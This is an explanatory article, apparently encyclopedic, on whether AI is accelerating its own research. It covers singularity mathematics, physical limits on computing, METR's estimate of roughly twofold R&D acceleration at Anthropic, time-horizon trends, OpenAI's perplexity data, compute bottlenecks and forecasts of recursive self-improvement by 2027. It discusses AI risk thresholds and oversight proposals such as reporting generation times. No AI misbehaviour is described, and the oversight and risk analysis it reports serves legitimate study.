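With the minimum, growth is exponential after the first six generations, so it never reaches infinity but is still extremely fast. This assumes that each generation doubles ability. If each one instead added a fixed amount equal to the starting ability, the total after 36 months would be only 25 times the start.

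For a singularity, shrinking generation times matter more than large gains. In one of the paper's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to ability, yet ability still reaches infinity in about 101 months if the unit is a month. But by the time ability has risen by 100, after about 64 months, a generation would have to take less than 10^−37 seconds, far less time than light takes to cross a proton.

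Real generation times range from seconds, for rewriting the code around a model, to decades, for developing a new way of making chips. The paper argues that the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. It describes a sequence of phases as plausible: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI shortens the loop, faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and then a plateau. A minimum generation time limits progress per calendar year, whereas Bennett's slow-growth law is stated in computation steps.

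Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will end in a singularity. Suppose an AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year, but its ability would always be finite. According to the paper, even a constant tenfold speed-up, which doesn't change the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year.

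### Physical limits

Physics limits how much computing AI can use to speed up AI research. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A one-gigawatt data centre can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second, however good its chips are.

Present hardware is far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. At the Landauer limit, the energy it uses for one operation could erase about 240 million bits. If an operation needs to erase about a thousand bits, the chip uses roughly 240,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for about 18 doublings in efficiency. A computer could in principle use even less than that minimum, because Bennett showed in 1973 that it can do any computation in reversible steps that erase almost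 nothing.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics and thermodynamics limit a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to about 5 × 10^50 operations per second and about 2 × 10^31 bits of memory. That is about 5 × 10^35 times the H100's speed and 3 × 10^19 times its memory. Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's computer, which would have to run at around a billion degrees.

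Jafari and colleagues use limits on power, memory and bandwidth to rule out a singularity, in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. This can't happen if the limits stop the rate of improvement from growing faster than in proportion to capability. But their standard scale for capability already has a maximum, because it measures how far an AI's errors have fallen towards the lowest possible level. An AI that starts with twice the minimum error on every task can gain at most ln 2 (about 0.69) units, whatever the exponent p.

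Faster hardware also doesn't necessarily make anyone more intelligent. In his 2012 essay *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and its whole environment ran a thousand times faster, outsiders would see a thousand years of its history in one year. The inhabitants would be no more intelligent, and would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. They could do mathematics much faster than we can, but they would have to wait for outside factories and laboratories, which is one reason to expect a minimum generation time.

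### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure the feedback loop in a real company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

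METR's main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
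| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old speed, and without AI's help it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that most of the help still comes from AI assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

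uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's summary in German, including its list of possible errors. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

Faster AI progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capabilities index had already started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A new technique can therefore double the pace without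 a feedback loop, so METR needs its internal evidence to show that something different happened at Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check most of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

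Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in May for its small sample and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

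METR also disagreed with Anthropic about its earlier, mid-July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Longer tasks

METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds on in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

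A constant doubling time means exponential growth, so the time horizon would never become infinite on this trend. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite once the machine stops failing. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

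The models do worse when a task requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug, so time horizons on checkable tasks probably overstate how much of AI research a model can take over.

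Naam, whose square law implied a ceiling on self-improvement, now bases his scepticism on data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that models complete 80% of real internal tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some difference is expected, because an expert who knows the code may finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders whose times METR uses.

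At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against treating benchmark horizons as a measure of real work, but weaker evidence that progress is slow, because researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate down.

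### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports pretraining results for models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The results are given as log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) on average, so lower is better. The models were tested on a part of OpenAI's code that they didn't train on.

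GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5's score corresponds to giving a typical next token a 37% chance, and the later model's to giving it a 47% chance. OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and expects further major abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

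The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier line is so flat. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it.

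OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. However, it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably make many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as happened in mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because, as he says, research on training relies more on experiments. A proof checker can test an idea in minutes, while testing a new training method may take weeks on a large computer.

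### Is computing for experiments the bottleneck?

If experiments take most of the time or money, more AI researchers won't speed up progress much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

A stricter model assumes that some of the work can't go any faster. A comment on a model by the METR researcher Kwa makes this point about programming. If half of the work isn't coding and can't speed up, then even infinitely fast coding can at most double output. The table applies both assumptions to research with a fixed amount of computing:

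| Increase in research labour | Speed of progress under Greenblatt's formula | Speed if half the work can't go faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | almost 2 times |

Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of progress with a fixed amount of computing power takes about 3.5 times as much labour. The twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress almost four times as fast, about twice the speedup METR estimates. Either the staff overestimate their productivity or something else holds them back.

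Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. If labour and computing both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a log scale. Counting the extra computing separately, he puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. If he is right, restricting computing for research would be an effective way to slow the feedback loop.

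METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't settle this, because experiments use separate computing from the training of final models. But experiments also received more computing every year before October 2025, so only faster growth in that computing could explain an acceleration. If the company bought the extra machines because AI had made them more useful, AI is still part of the cause. Naam mentions a similar analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration but left open how much came from AI.

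METR itself saw no evidence that a lack of computing power, data or ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 times as much computing makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Epoch also estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That makes AI researchers of a fixed ability much cheaper, but not necessarily the largest experiments.

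### Forecasts

Many forecasters expect the feedback loop to strengthen soon. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI is targeting March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

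These forecasts assume that AI will get better at the parts of research it can't yet do, such as choosing what to work on. Naam thinks the forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. But some cautious forecasts have also turned out wrong. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

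Generation times would help test these forecasts, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading companies to report them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, which is about one every month or two. However, training runs can overlap, so a full generation, in which a finished model helps design a successor and that successor finishes training, may take considerably longer.
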